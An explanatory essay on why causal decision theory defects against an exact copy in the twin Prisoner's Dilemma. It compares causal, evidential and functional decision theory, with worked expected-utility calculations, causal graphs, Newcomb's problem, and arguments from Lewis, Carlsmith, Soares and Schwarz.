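# Why causal decision theory defects against its own copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and whether choosing a mathematical object instead of an action can change that

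## What are the Prisoner's Dilemma, an exact copy and causal decision theory?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Decision theorists, who study what a rational agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, are especially interested in the version where the players are exact copies of each other and so will choose alike. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends defection even then. Yudkowsky, a critic of CDT, describes it in *Causal decision theories* as the dominant academic theory of rational choice as of 2016. Several rival proposals lead to cooperation by having the agent choose something more abstract than its physical act, such as the output of the mathematical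 function that both players compute.

### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation are usually credited with the game. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the idea to psychologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Staying silent is called cooperating, and confessing is called defecting.

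When the same two people play repeatedly, each can punish the other's past defections, which gives both an ordinary selfish reason to cooperate. A one-shot game removes that reason. The twin game is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, with no communication. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives it the payoffs below, where each cell lists the agent's winnings first and the twin's second.

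| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 / $1,000,000 | $0 / $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 / $0 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

The dollars stand for utility, which includes everything the agent cares about. She doesn't care whether her twin does well, feels no guilt, and values the last thousand dollars as much as the first. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) tells a story with the same amounts that makes the table easier to read. Each player may take a thousand dollars (defect) or decline it (cooperate), and whoever declines causes the other player to receive a million. Defecting therefore always gains an agent $1,000, and her twin's cooperation always gains her $1,000,000.

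One option *strictly dominates* another if it gives a better result in every possible state of the world. (It *weakly* dominates if it is never worse and sometimes better.) Here the states are the twin's two possible choices. If the twin cooperates, defecting pays $1,001,000 and cooperating pays $1,000,000. If the twin defects, defecting pays $1,000 and cooperating pays nothing. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation.

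But dominance alone is a poor guide to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. If the possibilities are divided this way, not studying dominates studying, but the reasoning is bad because studying makes a pass more likely. The principle needs a further condition. As Yudkowsky (2010) states it in *Timeless Decision Theory*, one should prefer A to B if A is better given X, A is better given not-X, and one's choice cannot causally affect X. Disputes about the twin game are largely about whether that last condition is the right one when X is the choice of a copy.

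### What makes the other player a copy

An exact copy runs the same program as the agent on the same input. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) describe an agent who can see that her opponent's code is identical to hers. She knows the code will yield the same policy in both of them, but the only way she can find out what that policy does is to make her decision.

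"Same input" means that everything the program reads is the same for both players. If one player sat in a red room and the other in a blue one, and the program read the colour of the walls, it could cooperate in one room and defect in the other without malfunctioning. A program that tossed a coin could also make different choices on identical inputs. The twin game rules out both possibilities because the program is deterministic and reads the same input in both rooms. If neither player malfunctions, their choices must match, so the only possible cells of the payoff table are mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

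A pocket calculator helps to separate three things that people tend to confuse when they use the word "copy". If someone enters 6288 + 1048 into two calculators of the same model, in separate rooms with no connection between them, both display 7336.

- The **program** is the list of steps that both machines follow, perhaps adding the digits column by column and carrying.
- An **instance** is one physical run of the program, in one room at one time. It needs a battery, and it can go wrong.
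- The **function** is the abstract rule that pairs any two numbers with their sum. It has no location and no battery, and its value for 6288 and 1048 is 7336 whether or not anyone ever builds a calculator.

Different programs can compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that two calculators can differ in design and still give equivalent answers, so long as both work. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, imagines Mayan engineers using a device of cords and pegs and cartographers in Song Dynasty China using an automated abacus. Both groups multiply 758439 by 990452, with no contact between their civilisations. Someone who knows that both devices multiply correctly can read the result off one and know what the other will show. Lewis also allows that a replica of a person could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, or a pattern of bits in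 a computer or of beads on an abacus, if the pattern corresponds to the person in the right way.

In the twin game, the program is the agent's entire decision procedure, the two players are its instances, and the *shared function* is the rule that maps a description of the situation to "cooperate" or "defect". Two facts about the calculators carry over to this game. Smashing the calculator in the first room does nothing to the display in the second. You can also read the first display and be almost certain what the second one shows, though a cosmic ray might have flipped a bit in one of them. Everyone in the debate accepts both facts, but they disagree about which one a person should attend to when she is in the position of one of the calculators.

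### Evidence and effects

Under both CDT and the older evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent maximises expected utility. For each act, she multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products, then chooses the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probabilities she uses. EDT uses the probabilities she would assign to the results if she learned that she had performed the act, while CDT uses probabilities based on what the act would bring about.

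The two usually go together, except in cases where correlation misleads. The standard example is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and fatal lung cancer. The cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of everyone else. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

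Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Then 89.2% of smokers and 10.8% of non-smokers get cancer, even though smoking harms none of them.

Write K for a full description of the factors that the agent's act cannot influence (here, whether she has the lesion), and u(a, K) for the average utility of doing act a when K holds. Summing over every possible K, the two rules are:

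EDT: value of a = Σ P(K | a) × u(a, K)

CDT: value of a = Σ P(K) × u(a, K)

EDT and CDT differ only in the weight they put on each K. EDT uses the probability of K *given that the agent does a*, while CDT uses her unconditional probability of K. Skyrms and Lewis each published essentially this CDT formula in the early 1980s. Where the act does influence further things, C, Skyrms writes u(a, K) as an average over them: Σ P(C | K, a) × u(C, K, a).

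Smoking has an expected utility of $11,000 with the lesion (a 1% chance of the million, plus the pleasure of smoking) and $991,000 without it. Refraining has an expected utility of $10,000 with the lesion and $990,000 without it. The probability that the agent has the lesion is 90% given that she smokes and 10% given that she refrains. EDT uses these conditional probabilities to value smoking at $109,000 and refraining at $892,000, so an evidential agent refrains. CDT uses a probability of 50% for both acts, which gives $501,000 for smoking and $500,000 for refraining, so a causal agent smokes.

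CDT would still put smoking ahead by exactly $1,000 if the chance of a lesion were 3% or 97% instead of one half, because smoking is $1,000 better with or without the lesion. More generally, if one act beats another in every state, and the agent cannot influence which state holds, CDT ranks that act higher whatever probabilities she gives the states. EDT does not always do so, because the probabilities it uses to weight the states can change from act to act.

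Most people agree with CDT here, and the case did much to win support for the theory. But it is a less decisive objection to EDT than it looks. According to the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells developed, the lesion works by giving the agent an urge to smoke, which she can notice before she acts. Once she has taken the urge into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT also lets her smoke. The figures above assume that she has no such advance evidence.

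### Graphs and interventions

There is another way to write CDT, using the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The lesion case has three nodes and two arrows:

Smoking ← Lesion → Cancer

The graph says how to build up the probability of any combination of values, by multiplying together the probability of each variable given its direct causes:

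P(lesion, smoking, cancer) = P(lesion) × P(smoking | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

*Conditioning* on smoking means learning that someone smokes and updating every other belief to fit. The news travels backwards along the arrow to the lesion and then forwards to cancer. An *intervention*, written do(smoking = yes), means setting the variable from outside, by some means that has nothing to do with its normal causes. On the graph this cuts the arrow into Smoking and leaves any arrows out of it in place. In the formula it deletes the middle factor:

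P(lesion, cancer | do(smoking = yes)) = P(lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

Setting smoking to yes or no leaves the lesion's probability at one half, so the chance of cancer is 50% either way. MacDermott and colleagues observe that a randomised trial could in principle measure such probabilities, whereas observation alone is enough to measure those EDT uses. If experimenters decided by coin toss who smoked, the lesion would be about equally common among smokers and non-smokers, and smoking would no longer correlate with cancer.

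In this notation, summing over possible outcomes o, the rules become:

EDT: value of a = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

CDT: value of a = Σ P(o | do(a)) × u(o)

CDT's do formula reduces to the earlier sum over K. Setting the act from outside cannot change the probability of anything the act does not cause, so every K keeps its weight P(K). If K includes every common cause of the act and the outcome, then given K, the outcome is equally likely whether the act was set from outside or came about normally. In the lesion case, both formulas give $501,000 and $500,000.

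Because of that proviso, philosophers have looked for cases where the versions give different answers. David Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981) suggested that the rival formulations of his day had more in common than it seemed, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they agree wherever their background assumptions hold. The do version came later, from Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour in 1994. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, raises three problems for it and thinks that fixing them leads back to more or less what Lewis and Skyrms had already proposed. Either version works for a case as simple as the lesion, but the do version has one advantage for thinking about copies: it makes explicit which variable the agent imagines setting. In CDT, this *choice variable* is the agent's own physical act.

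### Newcomb's problem

Much of the argument about copies uses a different puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. CDT recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus. Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side,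 with each player's choice serving as the prediction about the other, so writers on both sides routinely apply arguments about one puzzle to the other.

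## Why does causal decision theory defect against an exact copy?

A causal agent in the twin game needs only one probability, her credence that her twin will cooperate. Call it p. Her act cannot influence her twin's, so under CDT she uses the same p whichever act she is evaluating:

Value of cooperating = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p

Value of defecting = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

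Defecting is worth exactly $1,000 more at every p. This is the dominance argument in arithmetical form.

The lead is constant only because of the particular payoffs. Altair treats the general case, with utilities u₄ for a lone defector, u₃ for mutual cooperation, u₂ for mutual defection and u₁ for a lone cooperator. Defection then leads by p(u₄ − u₃) + (1 − p)(u₂ − u₁). Both brackets are positive in any Prisoner's Dilemma, so the lead may vary with p but is always positive. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two prisoners serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and her partner serves eight years. Confessing saves a prisoner one year if her partner is silent and three if her partner confesses. A prisoner who follows causal decision theory therefore confesses without needing to predict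 what her partner will do.

### Foreseeing one's own choice

It may seem that p can't be just any number when the other player is a copy. Whatever the agent learns about her own choice is also news about her twin's. As she works through the argument above, she will notice that she is about to defect, and p should fall towards zero. But the fall makes no difference to which act is better:

| Credence that the twin cooperates | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
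|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 |

Suppose she starts by leaning towards cooperation, with p close to 1. Defecting is still $1,000 better, so she can't settle on cooperating. She ends up confident that both players will defect, expects to win $1,000, and thinks she would get nothing by cooperating. According to *Decision Theories*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, a causal agent would defect against her copy even if she could prove that the two decisions will be identical.

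In some other problems, foreseeing one's choice does change what CDT recommends. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which an agent may take one of three boxes. The transparent box holds £100, and the contents of the red and green boxes depend on which box a very good predictor expected her to take. If he expected red, the red box holds £120 and the green box £130. If he expected green, the red box holds £90 and the green box £70. If he expected transparent, both hold £100. An agent who thinks the three predictions equally likely values red at about £103 and the others at £100, so she leans towards red. But she should then think that the predictor expected red, in which case green is better by £10.

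In another standard example, Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death has predicted which of two cities he will be in tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. The more he leans towards one city, the better the other looks, so he may never reach a stable decision. His decision can be unstable because the best city depends on the prediction. In the twin game, defecting is better whatever the twin does, so changing p doesn't change which act is better.

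### What the intervention cuts

The two players' acts are correlated because they have a common cause, the event that put one program into both rooms:

Agent's act ← Copying → Twin's act

Altair draws the same shape for the Prisoner's Dilemma in general. His common causes could be anything the two players share, such as having both studied decision theory at college. With exact copies, the copying event is enough to explain the whole correlation. Let the Copying variable record which program the two players received: one that returns "cooperate" on this input, or one that returns "defect". The probability of any combination is then

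P(program) × P(agent's act | program) × P(twin's act | program)

Each of the last two factors is either 1 or 0, because the program is deterministic.

Suppose the agent starts with a 30% credence that she and her twin received a program that cooperates. If she *learns* that she cooperates, she can infer which program both players received, and therefore what her twin does. If she instead imagines *setting* her act to "cooperate", the intervention removes the arrow from Copying to her own act in the causal graph but leaves the arrow from Copying to her twin's act.

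| | Chance that the twin cooperates | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Agent learns that she cooperates | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| Agent learns that she defects | 0% | $1,000 |
| Agent's act set to cooperate | 30% | $300,000 |
| Agent's act set to defect | 30% | $301,000 |

The third row gives a 70% chance that the agent cooperates while her twin defects, which is impossible for two working copies given the same input. The mismatch comes from the intervention itself, not from a false belief about her twin.

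In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares describes how a causal agent evaluates an act. She replaces the function at her own node of the graph with one that ignores its input and always returns that act. He applies this to a game he calls the mirror token trade, a Prisoner's Dilemma with smaller stakes against a perfect copy. The agent changes only her own node, so the other player still runs the original program. Evaluating cooperation this way is like taking two machines that run the same program and replacing the program on one of them with a single line that prints "cooperate", so that the machines are no longer copies.

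The dominance argument relies on such mismatches twice. If her twin cooperates, the agent compares mutual cooperation with defecting alone. If her twin defects, she compares mutual defection with cooperating alone. Exact copies can't choose differently, so in each case the $1,000 advantage of defecting is a difference between a possible cell of the payoff table and an impossible one.

This suggests a repair, which one reader proposed under Soares's post: delete the two mismatched cells before applying any decision theory, much as a chess program discards illegal moves before evaluating the rest. Cooperation then wins by $999,000. Another reader replied that this deletes either too few cells or too many. A deterministic program has only one output, so three of the four cells are impossible, and deleting all three leaves the agent with no choice. The repair therefore needs a rule for which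 impossible outcomes to keep. CDT has one, which is to vary the agent's act and hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, but this rule keeps the mismatched cells that the first reader wanted to delete.

### Where the assumption comes from

The case for defection looks better or worse depending on what "independent" means. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes three senses. Two propositions are *logically* independent if every combination of their truth and falsity is logically possible. They are *probabilistically* independent if learning one would leave the agent's credence in the other unchanged. They are *causally* independent if neither influences the other. Given that the players are working copies, their acts are independent only in the causal sense, because two of the four combinations of acts are ruled out and learning one player's act reveals the other's.

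On the textbook's account, both theories compute expected utility from a table of acts and states, but they disagree about which tables are legitimate. Causal theorists require only that the states be causally independent of the acts, and the twin's two possible choices are. Evidential theorists require probabilistic independence, which the twin's choices lack. Each side accuses the other of repeating the mistake of the student who saw no point in studying.

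The twin game can also be laid out with different states, "the twin matches" and "the twin differs":

| | Twin matches | Twin differs |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates in this table. With an exact copy, the first column, where the two acts match, has probability 1 whatever the agent does. The states are therefore probabilistically independent of her act, and EDT can use the table as it stands. CDT can't, because the table treats whether the acts match as fixed, while on the causal view the agent controls this by her own act, given what her twin in fact does.

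CDT assumes that an agent's decision is independent of other decisions made at the same moment. This doesn't follow from the fact that causes come before their effects. The first version of *Decision Theories* claimed that it did, because a causal agent lets one event affect the probability of another only if it happens first. A commenter objected that the decisions of identical twins are not independent, and that this requires no backwards causation, because both depend on a genetic makeup that was settled long before. The writer conceded the point, said that independence was the main assumption in its own right, and corrected the post.

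The commenter was right that the order of time doesn't produce independence, because simultaneous events can be correlated, normally through a common cause in their past. But a causal agent doesn't have to believe that the two acts are *statistically* independent. In the example above, she is certain that they match. She holds her twin's act fixed when she imagines changing her own because her act doesn't cause her twin's. Another commenter gave a case that shows this can be sensible. In a variant of the smoking lesion, one gene causes both a liking for chewing gum and throat abscesses. The decision to chew and the tendency to get abscesses aren't independent, but he thought everybody would agree that chewing is fine.

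Another commenter observed that CDT and EDT also disagree about the smoking lesion problem, which involves only one agent. So the assumption comes from how CDT handles any supposition about what the agent does, not from a special rule about other people's decisions.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that way of supposing with a historical example. Suppose that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. On the *indicative* reading, we add this to everything we already believe. Since we believe Hitler didn't use such weapons, we conclude that something must have stopped him, perhaps sabotage. On the *subjunctive* reading, we imagine a world that is like the real one up to 1944, departs from it just enough to include the weapons, and then follows the normal laws. In that world, Hitler probably uses them.

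EDT evaluates acts by indicative supposition and CDT by subjunctive supposition. An agent who adds "I cooperate" to her beliefs concludes that her twin cooperates too. If she instead asks what would happen *if she were to* cooperate, she holds fixed everything up to the moment of her act, including the copying event and the program already running in the other room, so her twin does whatever he was going to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on CDT, Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to Lewis that the theory use the probabilities of such "if I were to" statements, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. They were addressing Newcomb's problem, which requires saying what would have been in the box if the agent had chosen otherwise.

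So telling a causal agent more about how alike the two players are won't make her cooperate, because she already accepts that they are exactly alike. Her answer can change only if we change what she holds fixed when she imagines acting otherwise, for example by having her set the function that both players compute.

### How alike the players must be for evidential theory to cooperate

EDT has no need to hold the twin's act fixed, so its answer depends on how closely the two players match. Let q be the probability that they choose alike, given either act by the agent. Then:

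EDT value of cooperating = q × $1,000,000

EDT value of defecting = (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000q

Under EDT, cooperating is better when $2,000,000q is greater than $1,001,000, or when q is above 0.5005. For an exact copy, q is 1, so the expected value is $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting. At q = 0.5, the two players' choices are uncorrelated, and defecting is better by $1,000, as it is under CDT. With a fairly crude replica that matches the agent's choice 60% of the time, cooperating is better by $199,000.

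Lewis derives a more general threshold that allows a match to be more likely after one act than after the other. The probability of a match is q₁ if the agent cooperates and q₂ if she defects, and r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. In units of the million, cooperating is worth q₁ and defecting is worth (1 − q₂) + r. Cooperating is therefore worth more if q₁ + q₂ is greater than 1 + r, or equivalently if the average of the two probabilities is greater than (1 + r)/2. When r is 0.001, this threshold is again 0.5005. If the agent cares less about each further dollar as she gets richer, the thousand is worth more relative to the million and the threshold rises slightly.

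The threshold is this low because the million is so much bigger than the thousand. With the textbook's prison terms, EDT favours silence only if the prisoners are more than two-thirds likely to choose alike. The textbook puts that likelihood at 80%, so a silent prisoner expects 2.4 years and a confessing one expects 4.

### Lewis's argument that the two puzzles are one

Lewis wanted this low threshold for his argument that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. He reduces a prisoner's situation to three facts. She can take $1,000 or leave it. She may also receive $1,000,000, but nothing she does now affects whether she will. She receives the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves *his* thousand. The first two facts also hold for an agent facing Newcomb's problem, but she receives the million if and only if somebody predicted that she would leave her thousand.

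Lewis turns the second version of that third fact into the first by removing details he considers inessential. The prediction can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the agent can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome could justify one. The best such process is a simulation, in which a replica of the agent is put in a replica of her situation to see whether it takes the thousand. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

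For two ordinary prisoners, the last step is doubtful because a stranger may be a very bad replica. He meets the threshold for EDT and CDT to disagree if his choice predicts the other prisoner's slightly better than chance. If it doesn't, perhaps because both prisoners tend to choose at random, both theories recommend defection. There is no such doubt about an exact copy, which is the perfect simulation that the argument describes. Lewis notes that Nozick had already discussed a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins.

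In *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, Woodward (2006) objects to treating the two problems as the same. Lewis had called Prisoners' Dilemmas "deplorably common in real life", and Woodward replies that the common ones, such as trade disputes and price competition, are games that people play repeatedly, often with the same partner. He also points out that a fellow prisoner has preferences over the outcomes, whereas Newcomb's predictor has nothing obvious to gain. The first objection is a good reply to Lewis's remark, but it doesn't apply to the twin game, which the players face only once. The second identifies a real difference, but it doesn't affect the agent's calculation, because she doesn't care what her twin wins and he can't respond to what she does.

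The twin's preferences might still matter in a different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Prisoner's Dilemma reports an argument by Hurley that two players could cooperate as a joint action if each knows that the other is rational and how the other ranks the outcomes. If Hurley is right, the twin game offers a reason to cooperate that Newcomb's problem lacks, since a player cannot act jointly with the predictor. Neither of the expected-utility formulas above takes this reason into account.

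Another objection is that making the players alike spoils the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it removes the outcomes in which one player exploits the other. Exact copies do remove those outcomes, but a perfectly reliable predictor removes the corresponding ones from Newcomb's problem, where the agent can no longer take both boxes and find the million, or take one box and find it empty. The comparison holds as long as the copy is as accurate as the predictor. An exact copy corresponds to a perfect predictor, and a very good replica corresponds to a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

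Some philosophers who hesitate over the 99% version think the certain version is easy, because the agent is then choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with Howard Sobel, who argues that certainty changes nothing, because an agent who takes one box gets her million but would have got even more by taking both. Lewis likewise favours defection however certain the players are that they will decide alike. In the twin game, Sobel's argument implies that an agent who cooperated, and won $1,000,000 because her twin did the same, would have won $1,001,000 by defecting. This is correct if her twin would still have cooperated, as CDT has her suppose, but if her twin would have defected too, she would have won $1,000.

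## Is mutual defection a mistake, or the best a rational agent can do?

Two causal agents in the twin game win $1,000 each, while two cooperators would win $1,000,000 each. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about whether they show that the defectors reasoned badly.

### The symmetry argument

The case for cooperation starts from the fact that the two players reason alike. Whichever choice good reasoning leads the agent to make, it leads her twin to make too. Only mutual defection and mutual cooperation can happen, and each player gets $999,000 more from mutual cooperation. Good reasoning should therefore lead to cooperation.

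Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, called people who think this way "superrational". He thought that any reasoning that persuades one rational thinker will persuade them all, so they don't need to be copies. He denied that one person's choice mystically influences another's. He hoped that the United States and the Soviet Union would recognise the symmetry of their own position, and regretted that they had not.

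The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a version that doesn't rely on all rational people thinking alike. His players are two copies of a deterministic AI system in identical simulated rooms, too far apart for even light to carry news of one's choice to the other in time. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Each room also has a whiteboard, and whatever one copy writes on its board, the other writes too. A copy offered ten million dollars to make the two boards differ would fail however hard it tried. Carlsmith concludes that each copy in effect controls what the other writes, and whether the other sends the million, without causing either.

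Leslie (1991) had already described this kind of control, using a universe with two matching halves. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to throw a stone at the corresponding bird in his own, because his double will throw one too. He accepted that this "quasi-causing" isn't real causation, but thought it just as good for making sure things get done. *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a reply to Carlsmith, suggests that control over distant whiteboards seems magical only because of a faulty framing of the case.

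An obvious objection is that the copy's choice was already settled when the copying took place. Carlsmith replies that in a deterministic world the agent's own choice was settled then too, and we don't usually conclude that she has no choice. If she can choose her own act even though the past determines it, he sees no reason why she can't choose her copy's act in the same sense. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that nothing already settled can be up to her. But her deliberation causes her own act and doesn't cause her copy's, and causal theorists think this difference is what matters.

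### Whether rational players have to be copies

Hofstadter's version is much harder to defend than Carlsmith's. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, tries to derive Hofstadter's version from Carlsmith's. It argues that a replica with different hair or different tastes in food would still count as a replica, because all that matters is how the two players make decisions about Prisoner's Dilemmas. It then claims that two rational players make those decisions in the same way.

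One reader replied that rational agents can have different goals and very different procedures for pursuing them. He imagined that the post's author writes a program for a rational agent. The reader copies the code and adds one line telling his agent to defect whenever it meets the original. The two agents now behave identically except in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, where the altered agent gets the best result and the original gets the worst. The author answered that his agent would find the extra line by inspecting the altered code, and would defect in return. As the reader pointed out, this is a different reason for cooperating. It assumes that the players can read each other's programs, which is a much stronger assumption than that both are rational.

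The same reader thought it would be "insane" not to cooperate with a perfect twin. But he also pointed out that mutual defection is just as symmetrical as mutual cooperation, which is true even for exact copies. Symmetry reduces the four possible outcomes to these two but gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The argument for cooperation requires a further premise, that a rational agent should do whatever would be best if everyone who reasons like her did it. Causal theorists reject that premise.

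### The causal theorists' reply

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, cite Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce among the many decision theorists who think it rational to defect against a perfect copy. These theorists argue that each player should be judged by what she could affect. After mutual defection, neither player could have gained by changing only her own choice. This makes mutual defection a *Nash equilibrium*, and it is the only one in this game.

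A thought experiment philosophers use for Newcomb's problem also applies here. Suppose the agent has a friend who can see which button her twin has pressed and who wants her to be as rich as possible. Whether the twin has cooperated or defected, the friend will hope the agent defects. The agent already knows what the friend would advise, so she doesn't need to hear it.

A defender of cooperation can reply that the friend imagines an agent who could still either cooperate or defect, whatever her twin has done. If the twin has cooperated and both machines work, the agent will cooperate too. She could do otherwise only if something made the two players different, for instance if the friend spoke to her and nobody spoke to her twin.

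Causal theorists can accept all of this. They distinguish between whether an outcome could occur and what an act would cause. If the agent's program defects, she can't cooperate, yet everyone still thinks she should consider what cooperating would achieve. So even though she can't defect while her copy cooperates, defecting may still add $1,000 to her winnings.

This is a fair defence of the claim about effects, but Carlsmith points out a drawback. If the agent is 99% sure that her copy will defect, CDT gives cooperating an expected value of $10,000, although a player who cooperates in this game always wins $1,000,000. A causal theorist can answer that the $10,000 is only for comparing the two acts, not for predicting what the agent would win. But the theorist must then give up the natural idea that an act's expected value is the amount the agent should expect to get if she does it.

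### "Why aren't you rich?" without a predictor

Critics of CDT often ask why causal agents end up poorer than everyone else if they are rational. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while those who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that people who take both boxes don't think they were ever choosing between a million and a thousand. The million was either there or not, and if it was, they would get it whichever choice they made. On this view, the predictor offers better options to people it expects to choose irrationally. Anyone with enough money can reward a kind of irrationality in this way without making it rational.

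The twin game has no predictor. Nobody examines the players in advance or decides which of them deserves the better options, and all players face the same payoff table. Carlsmith therefore denies that cooperation here is an irrational act that somebody happens to be rewarding. A version of Lewis's answer is still available, though, because the two kinds of player don't meet the same opponents:

| | What she could win, given her twin's act | What she wins |
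|---|---|---|
| Agent in a pair of cooperators | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent in a pair of defectors | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

On the causal view, only the defector chooses the better of its two options, but the cooperator ends up richer because both of its options are far better than the defector's. A fair test of the acts would give both agents the same opponent, and then the defector would always finish $1,000 ahead.

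But this answer is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer can blame her low winnings on a predictor with an odd policy, while a defector in the twin game can only blame an opponent who runs the same program she does. She has to say that she was unlucky to meet someone who reasons exactly as she does. Whether that was bad luck or her own doing depends on whether her choice also settles his, which is what the two sides already disagreed about. Comparing winnings doesn't resolve that disagreement, though it does show that causal agents can do badly even when nobody has designed the game to penalize them.

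### The best act and the best algorithm

Two questions are easy to confuse: what a rational agent should do against its copy, and what program we should write for an agent that will meet its copy. Soares and Fallenstein separate them by considering when a programmer can change the code.

Suppose the copying has already happened and the programmer can edit only one of the two players. Her edit can't affect the other, so making her agent defect gains it $1,000. If she instead writes the program before anyone copies it, whatever she writes will run in both rooms. A program that cooperates will win $1,000,000 and one that defects will win $1,000, so she should write the one that cooperates.

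A programmer who follows CDT would agree with both of these answers. She writes the program before it is copied, so her choice causes what both players do. Nobody therefore needs to abandon CDT to accept that a cooperating program is the best one to write.

The disagreement is about what this implies for the agent once she is in the room. Soares and Fallenstein think she should cooperate there too, because she would do better by cooperating with any opponent guaranteed to act identically. A causal theorist can reply that the best program to install may sometimes tell an agent to do something irrational. Carlsmith accepts the general point. If a powerful being paid millions to anyone who believed Paris was in Ohio, it might be worth acquiring the belief, but the belief would still be false. His case for cooperation therefore doesn't rest on what the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand.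 He thinks the reasons for cooperating are just as good after the copying as before it.

The agent acts after the copying, like the programmer who edits one player, and can't cause anything in the other room. But she also knows that her program will do the same thing in both rooms, as the programmer who writes the original code does. CDT treats the lack of causal influence as decisive. Soares and Fallenstein object that this ignores the logical connection between the two acts.

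### Whether selection by payoff favours cooperators

If philosophical argument can't settle the matter, we might hope to settle it by comparing how well agents do when they follow each theory. The main rival to causal decision theory in such comparisons is *functional decision theory* (FDT), under which an agent asks which output of her decision function would have the best result. FDT recommends cooperating with an exact copy.

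In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that such a competition has a single winner, and he thinks the result depends on how we measure success. He regards the twin game as one of several cases where an irrational agent would be better off. Someone already facing a particular choice does best by following CDT. But an agent's decision rule can also affect which choices she faces, and an engineer who cares about the agent's lifetime winnings would take this into account. The engineer's answer would still depend on the environment, since it would be unwise to build an FDT agent if somebody gave FDT agents terrible options and CDT agents wonderful ones.

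Schwarz also gives a case in which nobody punishes FDT agents for following FDT. A man is wondering whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. He would rather exist unhappily than not at all, so FDT recommends having children. Men who follow FDT therefore lead much worse lives than men who follow CDT.

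Changing what an agent values can also make her cooperate, even if she still follows CDT. In Schwarz's version of the twin game, a prisoner who cared about her clone's sentence as much as her own would stay silent. With the payoffs used here, an agent who valued her twin's winnings as much as her own would also cooperate. If he cooperated, cooperating would be worth $2,000,000 to her and defecting $1,001,000. If he defected, cooperating would be worth $1,001,000 and defecting $2,000. Schwarz thinks that evolution may have made people cooperative by giving them concern for others instead of a different decision theory. This explains how cooperation could evolve, but it doesn't help an agent who cares only about herself.

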